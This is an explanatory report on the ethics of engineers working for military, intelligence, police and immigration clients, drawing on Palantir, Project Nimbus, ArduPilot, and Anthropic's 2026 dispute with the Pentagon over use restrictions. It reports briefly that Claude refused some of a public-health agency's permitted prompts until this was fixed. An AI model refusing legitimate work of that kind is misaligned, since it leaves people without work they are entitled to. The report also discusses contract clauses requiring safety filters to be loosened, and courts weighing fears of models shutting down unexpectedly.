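# Whether engineers should work for military, intelligence, police and immigration enforcement clients

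## What the question is and how it arose

Armed forces, intelligence agencies, police forces and immigration authorities depend on software. Some of the engineers who write it work for the agencies themselves, others work for companies that sell to the agencies, and a few publish free code that an agency later uses. Any of them may have to decide whether to take or decline such work, and whether to stay in it or leave. Most people think these institutions are necessary, many think they are dangerous, and plenty think both.

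Two larger questions are closely related to this one. Voters and legislatures decide whether the institution should exist, and executives and directors decide whether a company should sell to it. Answering those questions does not settle what an engineer should do. A person may believe that every country needs an army and still be unwilling to model its missiles. Another may think an immigration agency is badly run and take a job there because someone careful ought to be handling its data. An employee who thinks her company was wrong to sign a military contract may stay because her own work has no part in it. The larger questions do bear on the engineer's decision, and someone convinced that an institution does nothing but harm has little left to weigh. But anyone who thinks an institution is necessary and some of its conduct is wrong still has to decide whether to work for it.

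### Three classes of client

The phrase "grey area", as a name for such clients, comes from Nabeel Qureshi's essay *Reflections on Palantir* (2024). Qureshi worked at Palantir for eight years from 2015. The company sells software that brings an organisation's scattered records together so that its staff can search and act on them. Its customers have included Airbus, hospitals and spy agencies. In those years, protesters regularly gathered outside its office, and Silicon Valley job fairs threw its recruiters out because the company worked with the government. In discussing the moral argument, Qureshi sorted the company's work into three classes.

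The first class is morally neutral work, which is ordinary corporate work for clients such as a parcel carrier, a pharmacy chain or a bank. The second is unambiguously good work, such as pandemic response with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and work against child sexual abuse images with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The third is the grey areas, which involve "morally thorny, difficult decisions" and include work for health insurers, oil companies, immigration enforcement, the military, spy agencies and the police. He grants that the classes are imperfect. He thinks there is no general answer to whether engineers should work with clients in the third class, although he leans towards engagement. He still held Palantir shares when he wrote, and he had spent most of his time at the company on healthcare and biology.

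A grey-area client is an institution whose work involves morally hard decisions on which reasonable people disagree. This report uses the term only for military, intelligence, police and immigration enforcement bodies, which share the state's authority to watch, detain or kill. It excludes the health insurers and oil companies on Qureshi's list, which fit the description but lack that authority.

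Many people on both sides of this disagreement are sure of their position and would not call weapons work morally grey. Qureshi recalls that his first team lead was an army veteran and former police SWAT officer, and that Palantir attracted engineers who wanted to serve their country and found few other technology companies that welcomed them. By contrast, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, two AI researchers in Montreal, hold in *The implicated scientist* (2026) that killing a human being is always a profound and irreparable harm.

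Sorting by client is also rather coarse, since the answer can differ within a single client. By Qureshi's own account, Palantir stopped working during the first Trump administration with the branch of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement that carries out deportations, but kept working with the agency's investigative branch. An engineer who knows only the type of client knows little more than that the work needs a closer look.

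### Where the engineer stands

Engineers come to these clients from four positions, and the choice looks different from each.

An engineer can work for the agency itself. *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (Terrill, 2026) reports a recruitment drive that the department presents as part of a strategy to automate and improve government technology. The Office of Personnel Management's *Mission Engineer* announcement lists a post, open until 22 December 2026, at the Department of War, as the US administration now calls the Department of Defense. The engineer writes C++ code to simulate sensors, missiles and aircraft, uses the simulations to estimate whether a weapon will survive and a mission succeed, and briefs senior leaders on where to invest. The job pays between $143,913 and $187,093 a year, lasts two years with a possible extension to four, and requires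 a top-secret clearance. Applicants can have little doubt about the purpose of the work, but they may not learn which weapons it involves until they have the clearance.

A specialist contractor is a company that does much of its business with such clients. Palantir's *Forward Deployed Software Engineer* (2026) posting, from August, advertises an intelligence job in Washington working directly with customers. Qureshi, who held the same title, says engineers in the role spend three or four days a week in the client's offices, usually in a team of four or five, building whatever solves the client's problem. Other engineers stay at the company and turn those improvised tools into finished products that can be sold elsewhere. Qureshi's first assignment was a year at the Airbus factory in Toulouse, working on software that tracked work orders and missing parts for the A350 airliner. A developer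 who turns a tool built for a factory into a product may never meet the intelligence analyst who uses it next.

General technology companies may have armies or police forces among their customers. Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, in May 2023 and worked in London on using AI to route electricity through the national grid with less waste and lower carbon emissions. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she knew nothing at the time about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israeli public bodies. Google maintains that this work is not directed at sensitive or classified military tasks, but Breese cites leaked training materials, which indicate that Israel's defence ministry had access to Google's AI tools, and press reports that the ministry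 used them to identify and watch Palestinians. Liguori objected to building her grid software for a company that held the contract, though nothing in her account indicates that the military used the software, and she resigned in October 2026.

Finally, an engineer can write open tools that anyone may download and alter. ArduPilot is a free autopilot for drones and other unmanned vehicles, popular with hobbyists. Its maintainers review and merge other people's changes to the code. Under its developer code of conduct (ArduPilot, 2018), team members pledge not to knowingly support the weaponisation of systems that run the software. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service used drones to attack air bases deep inside Russia. The journal article *ArduPilot* describes the drones as cheap, improvised quadcopters guided by the software. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open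 Source Software* put the damage at a third of Russia's strategic long-range bombers, and quoted a founder of the project, Chris Anderson, marvelling that the code had started in his basement eighteen years before.

That attack is a clear example of an end use, which is what the client finally does with a product, as opposed to what its makers designed it for or sold it for. ArduPilot's developers had pledged in writing to aim for peaceful uses, but the pledge binds only the people who write the code, because those who fly with it never signed. In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a developer told a worried user that military use was regrettable and that the team could do little except decline to support or advertise it.

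The further engineers are from the agency, the less they can foresee and control how their work is used. The mission engineer knows the client before applying and can choose not to apply. The Palantir engineer works in the client's building and sees much of what happens there. Liguori did not learn what Nimbus meant until after she had joined, and when she withdrew her labour, the project lost only a colleague. ArduPilot's developers had given their work away before anybody fitted it to an attack drone. Many people would add that responsibility also shrinks with distance, but that is a disputed moral claim.

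### How it reached ordinary technology firms

When armed forces paid for much of the world's advanced technology, the engineers who built it usually knew who was paying. The Congressional Research Service's *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (2021) shows how far defence's share of research funding has fallen. American defence research alone made up 36 per cent of the world's research and development spending in 1960, but only 3.1 per cent in 2019. In 1960 the US federal government also funded about twice as much research as American business did. By 2019 business paid for 71 per cent of American research and the federal government for 21 per cent.

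In constant dollars, federal spending more than doubled over those six decades, but business spending rose to more than fifteen times its 1960 level, and other countries' spending also rose steeply. Companies invested in AI, processors, robotics and software because they expected customers for them. Armed forces wanted all of these too, so the Pentagon had to turn to commercial suppliers. It set up a presence in technology hubs and looked for ways to adapt products that companies had developed for other customers.

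University AI researchers have faced a version of this question for sixty years, whether or not they noticed it. According to Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, the US Department of Defense has funded AI research steadily since the 1960s, and in the 1980s American policy deliberately adopted a strategy of "dual use", the joint development of technology for civilian and military purposes. They also cite a study by Widder and colleagues of Pentagon grant calls between 2007 and 2023. It found signs that even programmes for "basic research", which supposedly has no particular application in view, favoured proposals that matched the department's objectives. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia oppose military AI, but the funding history does not depend on their politics.

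More recently, the question has extended to general-purpose technologies, which have both civilian and coercive uses, such as language models and cloud services that rent out storage and computing power. A radar manufacturer hires people to make radar, but a cloud company can take on a military customer by signing a contract, after which its existing engineers and data centres serve that customer too. In 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, to put their AI on its classified networks.

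People hired for civilian work thus find the military using what they build, though they have not changed jobs. Laura Nolan resigned from Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, by the *Fortune* reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026), Laura Nolan says that staff who build general-purpose AI did not necessarily expect to be working for a defence contractor. A DeepMind researcher told the same reporter that many colleagues had not heard of Google's new Pentagon agreement, because the company had never clearly told them about it.

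The strength of an engineer's objection that military work came as a surprise depends on when they joined. After Maven, Google publicly pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but it removed the pledge in February 2025. Engineers hired before then had that promise to rely on, while someone who accepts an offer from Google today does not and can read about its military contracts in the newspapers first.

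### The terms of the argument

Liguori says that Google was complicit in what she regards as a genocide in Gaza. Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. A defender of the contract can therefore dispute either that there was a wrong or that Google contributed enough to share responsibility for it. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia prefer a weaker notion from the scholar Michael Rothberg, the "implicated subject", who contributes to a harmful system or benefits from it without controlling it or doing the harm directly. They treat being implicated as a reason to act, but not as grounds for blame. An engineer who rejects the word "complicit" may find it harder to deny being implicated in this sense.

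Others care more about the result than the taint. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given engineer refused. The counterfactual effect of a choice is the difference it makes to what happens. If the first choice for the mission engineer's post declines and the runner-up writes equally good simulations, the first candidate was highly replaceable and the refusal had almost no counterfactual effect on the missiles. Companies can be replaceable too. When the AI company Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms in 2026, several competitors accepted them.

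People already inside an organisation can argue for change or leave, options usually called voice and exit. Liguori used both. She wrote to her team, asked for a discussion at a meeting and signed a petition with more than 600 colleagues before she resigned. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stressed that she resigned over current military contracts, not fears of a future AI catastrophe. Liguori's former colleague Alex Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, also describes fighting from the inside before leaving.

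Selective refusal, which lies between the two, means declining particular projects or uses while accepting other work for the same client or employer. ArduPilot's developers practise a form of it by supporting search-and-rescue equipment and refusing to help with weapons, though one of them concedes that the border can be thin. How much of any of this an employer will tolerate depends on employee leverage, the power of staff to change a decision because their departure or refusal would be costly. In 2018, Google's staff had enough leverage to make the company let the Maven contract lapse. Laura Nolan thinks that layoffs have since weakened it.

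The remaining terms come from contracts and company policy. An any-lawful-use clause lets a government client use a product for any legal purpose, and Google accepted one for its Gemini models in 2026. A use restriction rules out some end uses through a contract, a policy or a technical limit. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* contains one prohibiting "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals".

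A red line is a use or event that a person or company says in advance it will not support. Anthropic drew two, against mass spying on Americans and killing without human involvement, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. The Pentagon blacklisted the company from military contracts, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Google's agreement with the Pentagon also mentions domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, as uses its AI "is not intended for". Experts cited by Beatrice Nolan think this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

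## Finding out what the client will do with the work

In March 2026 Google gave the Pentagon's workforce of three million eight ready-made agents built on its Gemini models. They summarise meeting notes, build budgets and check planned actions against defence strategy, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The following month Google agreed to let the Pentagon run Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. An engineer who improves Gemini contributes to both, but it makes little sense to judge them together, because the first is mostly office work and the second could include helping to pick targets.

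### What to ask

Six questions cover most of what an engineer needs to know before forming a moral view of a job offer or a new project at their current employer.

1. Who uses the product? "The Department of War" is too broad an answer, since a payroll office and a targeting cell both belong to it.
2. Which decisions does it feed? A program that ranks trucks for repair and one that ranks people for arrest may share most of their code.
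3. Under what legal authority does the client act? A judge's warrant, a statute and a commander's wartime powers have different limits and different overseers.
4. Which uses are off limits, and does the limit come from law, contract, company policy or the software itself?
5. Who can see how the client actually uses it?
6. Who can stop a use that breaks the rules?

The last two are easy to skip. If nobody outside the client can see a breach or act on it, the engineer is relying on the client's good faith rather than on a safeguard, though that trust may be justified.

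### Where the answers are

Procurement notices are a good place to start. Governments publish many of their tenders and contract awards, and a notice usually lists the buying office, the price and the purpose, but it may not list every supplier. The Pentagon got Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through other companies' platforms, so a search for contracts with Anthropic could have missed much of the Pentagon's use of it.

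The E-Government Act of 2002 requires American civilian agencies to publish privacy impact assessments for systems that hold personal data. These assessments set out what a system collects, why, under what authority and who receives the data. The act exempts national security systems, so an engineer can expect to find an assessment for an immigration database but not for a military intelligence tool. Reports by inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, cover what agencies did as well as what they planned, but often appear years later.

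Court filings can be the most revealing source, because a lawsuit forces both sides to put facts on record. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out what Anthropic and the government both accepted about the military's use of Claude. Intelligence and defence agencies had used it since 2024. The usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see military users' prompts. It had no technical means of enforcing the policy, which Lin called "a purely contractual limit", and it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

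An engineer at Anthropic in 2025 would have wanted to know all of this. The record is unusually full, but it lacks details of the operations themselves. During one operation, an Anthropic executive questioned a military software vendor about Claude's role. The filings don't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task or that anyone should do it.

Engineers who build general products can learn the least about how secretive clients use their work. A cleared engineer at an agency may know exactly what a tool does but be forbidden to discuss it. Neither Google's engineers nor their managers can find out how their product is used on the Pentagon's most sensitive networks, which are "air-gapped", meaning that they have no connection to the public internet. According to The Next Web, this prevents Google from seeing the queries, the answers or the decisions that follow. Hundreds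 of Google employees made this the main point of a letter urging the company to refuse classified work.

### How to read a use restriction

To protect anyone in practice, a restriction must put a duty on the client, define the forbidden use, give somebody a way to detect a breach, and set a consequence for one. Most of the argument over the Pentagon's 2026 agreements is about which of these parts are missing.

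Google's agreement, as Beatrice Nolan describes it, lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful purpose". It also states that Gemini "is not intended for", and "should not be used for", mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight. The first phrase describes an intention and the second is advice, whereas contract drafters use "shall not" or "must not" to create an obligation. If an officer used Gemini for mass surveillance, Google would have trouble identifying a promise that the Pentagon had broken. The word "appropriate" weakens the clause further, because the agreement as reported does not let Google decide how much oversight is appropriate.

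OpenAI's published terms are worded more firmly. They bar "deliberate" surveillance of Americans, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thinks they seem to give a real contractual guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance. But an agency that collects Americans' messages while spying on foreigners can call the collection incidental rather than deliberate. The terms also forbid OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the agreement fixes those rules as they stood at signing, so a later policy change would not loosen the ban. Bullock cautions that the company has published only part of the contract and that other clauses might undermine these assurances.

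Anthropic wanted flat prohibitions, while the Pentagon asked it to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two.

| Term | Google, in Beatrice Nolan's account | OpenAI, in its published terms | Anthropic's offer, in the Northern District of California record |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Any lawful purpose | All lawful purposes | Most earlier restrictions dropped |
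| Surveillance of Americans | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance | Bans deliberate surveillance | Bans mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | Bans independent control where existing rules require a human | Bans lethal autonomous warfare |
| Veto over operations | None | None in the published terms | None claimed; exceptions to the two bans in dispute |
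| Safety filters | Google must adjust them at the government's request | No such duty in the published terms | Military version could record risk scores but not intervene |

All three surveillance limits protect only Americans, so an engineer in London or Montreal can't rely on them to prevent mass surveillance of her own country.

The Google clause on safety filters deserves more attention than it usually gets. Filters are the parts of an AI product that detect and refuse certain requests, and they are the only kind of restriction that works even when the seller cannot see how the product is being used. Bullock reads the clause as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful that it wants to do. There is a practical case for such a duty, since public-health laboratories need software that will answer questions about pathogens. In 2025 the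 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. But Anthropic chose to make that change, while Google has promised to make changes it has not yet seen.

A firm ban does not solve the problem of detecting violations either. Anthropic's limits depended on the Pentagon's honesty as much as Google's do. Anthropic's two bans still had some force, because a military lawyer can tell staff to obey a flat prohibition and an inspector general can measure conduct against it. The Pentagon's long effort to remove the bans suggests that it expected them to restrict what it could do.

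### What "lawful" allows

The reader has to know the law to know what an any-lawful-use clause forbids. The law on surveillance is looser than many people assume. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, wrote during the dispute that mass surveillance violates the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Several statutes also seem to prohibit it.

The gap lies in data that anyone can buy. Phone apps pass location records to data brokers, who sell them on. Police generally need a warrant to get a detailed history of someone's movements from a phone company, because they are compelling the company to hand it over, whereas a broker sells similar records willingly. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that existing US law lets the authorities buy such data and feed it to AI systems, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance of Americans. A single purchase may reveal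 little, but the intrusion comes from combining the records into a picture of one person's life and doing the same for millions of people, which used to take more analysts than any agency had.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this argument to the Pentagon in emails that later became evidence, writing that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The company also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In March 2026, OpenAI amended its terms so that the ban on deliberate surveillance also covers commercially acquired personal data. The amendment would make little sense if "all lawful purposes" had already excluded such surveillance.

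Someone who trusts Congress to close the gap may still accept an any-lawful-use clause. Unlike a company's usage policy, the law is public, applies to every supplier, and can be changed by voters. But this position depends on a judgement about how fast legislatures act, and an engineer who signs on today will work under current law.

### The case for any-lawful-use clauses

The Pentagon's main argument is that the government, rather than a contractor, should decide how the military uses AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. At a meeting with Anthropic in February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other vendors who would never hold "veto power" over it. The president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that writes the laws they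 fight under are elected, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is not. Many people who distrust this administration would accept the same reasoning if a contractor tried to stop a president they liked from defending an ally.

Another argument is operational. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Officers in the middle of a missile attack could not reasonably make such a call. Anthropic denied wanting any say over operations. Amodei wrote publicly that the department "not private companies, makes military decisions" and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any limits on the chain of command beyond its usage policy. The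 two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a flat ban with an exception procedure gives the seller a veto over exceptions.

The strongest worry on the government's side is that developers train a model to avoid certain things, but no one can fully predict when it will avoid them. This worry applies whatever Anthropic's motives are. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". This unpredictability is a reason to test any model hard before relying on it, but a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, because the government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other similarly opaque AI model.

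Unpredictability is also a reason for Anthropic's limit on weapons. The company said Claude was not yet reliable enough for this use. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, agreed and wrote that no large language model in its current form belongs in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. But the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called Anthropic's standards "a bare minimum" and found the company's existing military work alarming.

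Companies that accepted the clause had reasons to do so. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. It can also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar language, and that refusing carries serious legal and business risks, as Anthropic found. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's red lines, then signed its own deal hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI won better terms despite having signed early, but only after a public backlash.

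A Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the company's deal conceded to Beatrice Nolan that today's language models are too large and slow to run on a drone. But the researcher worried that once every supplier had handed over general-purpose AI with few constraints, it would be hard to tighten the terms for later, more capable systems.

### The Anthropic dispute

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon were good until the autumn of 2025. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two bans were in force throughout. Then the department began planning to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and demanded "all lawful uses" as a condition.

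Michael and Amodei traded draft language by email from December. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later remarked that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to national security. Amodei, who had offered several times to help the department move to another supplier, publicly refused on 26 February.

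The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that depended on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Congress had written the designation to address the risk that an adversary might sabotage a sensitive system by planting something harmful in it. In a four-page justification, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

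Hegseth had used two statutes that Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts, so it sued in both on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and one of the designations in the San Francisco case. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reviewed its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June.

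The final rulings conflicted. On 27 August Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. By then the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and its case rested on whether it could trust the company. Lin made clear that the department may buy its AI from whomever it likes but may not use sweeping penalties against a critic.

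Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters reported that Katsas, writing for the majority, found it reasonable to treat the contractual limits themselves as a risk, citing the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented.

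Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary to interpret the statute when Congress's own words show which threats it meant. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what might count as a risk. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, so its warning is unsurprising, but any supplier that wants to negotiate use restrictions now has reason to ask its lawyers about this uncertainty.

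Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress may settle part of the matter first. A defence bill under discussion in July would bar the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

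As of the start of December 2026, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the surviving designation. Lin's judgment bars agencies from enforcing the government-wide ban and Hegseth from ordering contractors to cut all ties with the company. An engineer whose employer promises to refuse certain uses of its work should assume that the employer could lose the contract for keeping that promise. It is unsettled how much more the government may lawfully take away.

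### Project Nimbus and the power to withdraw

Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying a product, whereas Israel's government appears to have secured continued supply by contract. Project Nimbus, the country's 2021 cloud agreement with Google and Amazon, has an initial term of seven years. Its full text is not public, but in October 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, described its terms from leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract.

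By that account, the two companies cannot restrict how Israeli public bodies, including the military and security services, use their cloud products. They cannot suspend or withdraw service even if a customer breaks their standard terms of use, and they face financial penalties for doing so. Israeli officials wanted these terms because they foresaw that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might press the companies to pull out. The contract reportedly also requires a coded warning. If a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the company makes a small payment in shekels, and the amount matches the dialling code of the court's country.

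Google and Amazon both denied evading their legal obligations. Google has long said that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Outsiders will find the dispute over those terms hard to settle, because a customer can agree to a policy in a contract that gives the seller no power to enforce it.

A state has good reason to want such guarantees. Once its tax records, hospital systems and defence data are in a foreign company's data centres, a sudden withdrawal of service could disable much of its government, and few finance ministries would leave that decision to an American company's board. Allies of the United States that buy American cloud services have similar fears. But the guarantees protect every use, including those the seller would otherwise refuse to support.

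In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, which learned of this use from the journalists, reviewed its own business records without looking at the customer's data. It found evidence that supported parts of the story, and in September it cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services. It could do this because it had kept the right to enforce its terms. Under the reported terms of Nimbus, Google and Amazon would have had to keep the service running or break the contract.

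## Judging military and intelligence work

An engineer who learns that her image-recognition code will help an air force choose targets still has to decide whether that is wrong. She can judge military work by tests that philosophers, theologians and lawyers have refined over centuries. Spying has no equally settled tradition, but the mathematicians who argued about it after 2013 used similar ideas of necessity and sparing the innocent.

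### Just war theory for people who never fight

Pacifists think war is never justified, and some strategists think morality has no place in it. Just war theorists seek what Lazar (2017) calls "a middle path: to justify war, but also to limit it".

One set of just war principles covers the decision to fight. A state needs a just cause, which normally means defending itself or others against attack. A legitimate government must make the decision, with the right intention and only as a last resort, because killing is unnecessary if peaceful means would have worked.

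Other principles cover conduct during the war. Soldiers may aim only at people who take part in the enemy's war effort. They may not use more force than they need, and the harm they do must be in proportion to what they gain. These rules permit some civilian deaths. A commander may bomb an ammunition depot even if he foresees that the blast will kill a family living beside it, but only if destroying the depot is worth that many innocent lives and no safer method would work.

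Just war theory traditionally addressed rulers and soldiers. Fichtelberg (2006), in *Applying the Rules of Just War Theory to Engineers in the Arms Industry*, extends it to the people who design weapons. He anticipates the objection that engineers are civilians who owe loyalty to an employer and never choose a target. But a civilian who takes up arms has to spare the innocent just as a soldier does, so being a civilian is not an excuse. Most people also accept that loyalty to an employer has limits, which is why they admire some whistleblowers. Since the Nuremberg trials, soldiers have not been able to excuse war crimes by saying they were following orders.

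Fichtelberg thinks engineers have a "second order responsibility", which differs from that of soldiers and is similar to that of an accessory who gives a criminal material help. He holds engineers responsible for which company they join, including whom it sells to, and for which kinds of weapon they develop. But he does not blame the designer of "a perfectly normal weapon of war" if someone later turns it on civilians.

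The choice of client is harder to get right, because weapons outlast governments. The Pentagon's mission engineer may simulate a missile that enters service in ten years, and a future president may fire it in thirty. She cannot check whether a war that has not begun has a just cause, so she can only look at how the client has used force recently, who can overrule it and where else the product may go. Fichtelberg points out that American arms makers sell to governments around the world, so an engineer who wants to defend her own country may end up arming another.

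The rules of conduct are easier to apply in advance, because whether a weapon can be used within them depends partly on its design. Cluster bombs scatter small explosives over a wide area, and some lie unexploded in fields for years. Their designer can know that from the start, even without knowing who will be in power when they are used.

### Defence, deterrence and precision

People who defend weapons work usually begin with invasion, and since 2022 their standard example has been Ukraine. Russia invaded without having been attacked, so Ukraine's cause is about as clear as any in war. A programmer who improves Ukraine's air defences helps protect cities from missiles. Autonomous drones and ground robots have given Ukraine a tactical advantage, according to *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Engineers developed many of these machines during the war, but Ukraine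 also relied on anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles that engineers in other countries had designed decades earlier. If those engineers had refused to do weapons work until a country was invaded, the missiles would not have been ready in time.

Deterrence extends the argument to countries at peace. A weapon that deters an enemy from attacking serves its purpose without killing anyone, and an engineer in Finland or Taiwan may reasonably hope that nobody will ever fire her missile. But no one can observe the wars that deterrence prevented, so supporters of almost any weapon can claim that it prevented one. A neighbouring country may also see the missile as preparation for an attack and build more of its own.

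According to the argument from precision, wars will happen, and more precise weapons can make them less deadly for bystanders. A guided bomb is more likely than an unguided one to hit a bridge and miss the hospital next to it. But the number of civilians killed depends on the number of strikes as well as the harm each one does. If better targeting halves the deaths per strike but an air force strikes three times as often, civilian deaths rise by half. The American air strikes on Iran in 2026 raised this worry. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that AI-assisted target selection let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time, and reports of civilian casualties. Those reports do not show whether slower targeting would have killed more or fewer people.

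In *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh offers a stranger defence of the arms industry. He imagines a platoon whose members keep dying as they try to rescue a wounded comrade from a sniper's line of fire. They escape only because one of them, a psychopath, shoots the wounded man. MacIntosh thinks decent people sometimes need someone without scruples to do what they cannot, and that a profit-seeking arms industry does this for the rest of society. He adds that selling to whoever can pay favours rich cultures, which in the long run tend to be morally better. The victims of a wealthy aggressor would disagree. Even if the argument succeeds, it is awkward for an engineer with a conscience, because it makes the industry's usefulness depend partly on a lack of scruples.

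### John Forge's case against weapons research

The philosopher John Forge does not think a good cause is enough to justify weapons research. *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007) begins with the rifle that Mikhail Kalashnikov invented in 1946 to protect the Soviet Union. In old age Kalashnikov told *The Times* that he did not worry when people used it for national liberation or defence, but that it distressed him to see it kill peaceful people. Soviet troops had carried it in Afghanistan, and al-Qaeda fighters were using it in Iraq. A weapons researcher produces a design, and anyone with the materials and skill can keep building from it after the first weapons wear out. Enthusiasts still build the onager, for example, a catapult designed more than two thousand years ago.

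The physicist Leo Szilard lost control of his work much faster. He pressed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one. By 1945 it was clear that Germany had no bomb programme. In June of that year, Szilard and other scientists proposed demonstrating the weapon on an uninhabited island. The American government ignored them and dropped two bombs on Japanese cities.

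Forge's argument from these cases begins with two rules: it is wrong to harm people without justification, and it is wrong to knowingly provide the means to harm them unless the harm is justified. He calls the second the "means principle". A weapons designer knows that she is providing such means because weapons exist to kill and destroy, whereas a lorry designer can deny this even if armies buy the lorries. But the weapons designer cannot know who will use her design or in which war, so she cannot know that the harm will be justified.

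Forge's position has become stricter over time. In an earlier paper, *The Morality of weapons research*, he wrote that his account of the engineer's duty was not "absolutist". In 2007 he allowed weapons research only when a country faced an immediate threat of aggression. He suggested that researchers keep the patents, license their designs to the state until the threat had passed, and then have the remaining weapons destroyed. He admitted that this might sound utopian. In later work he argued that weapons research is never permissible.

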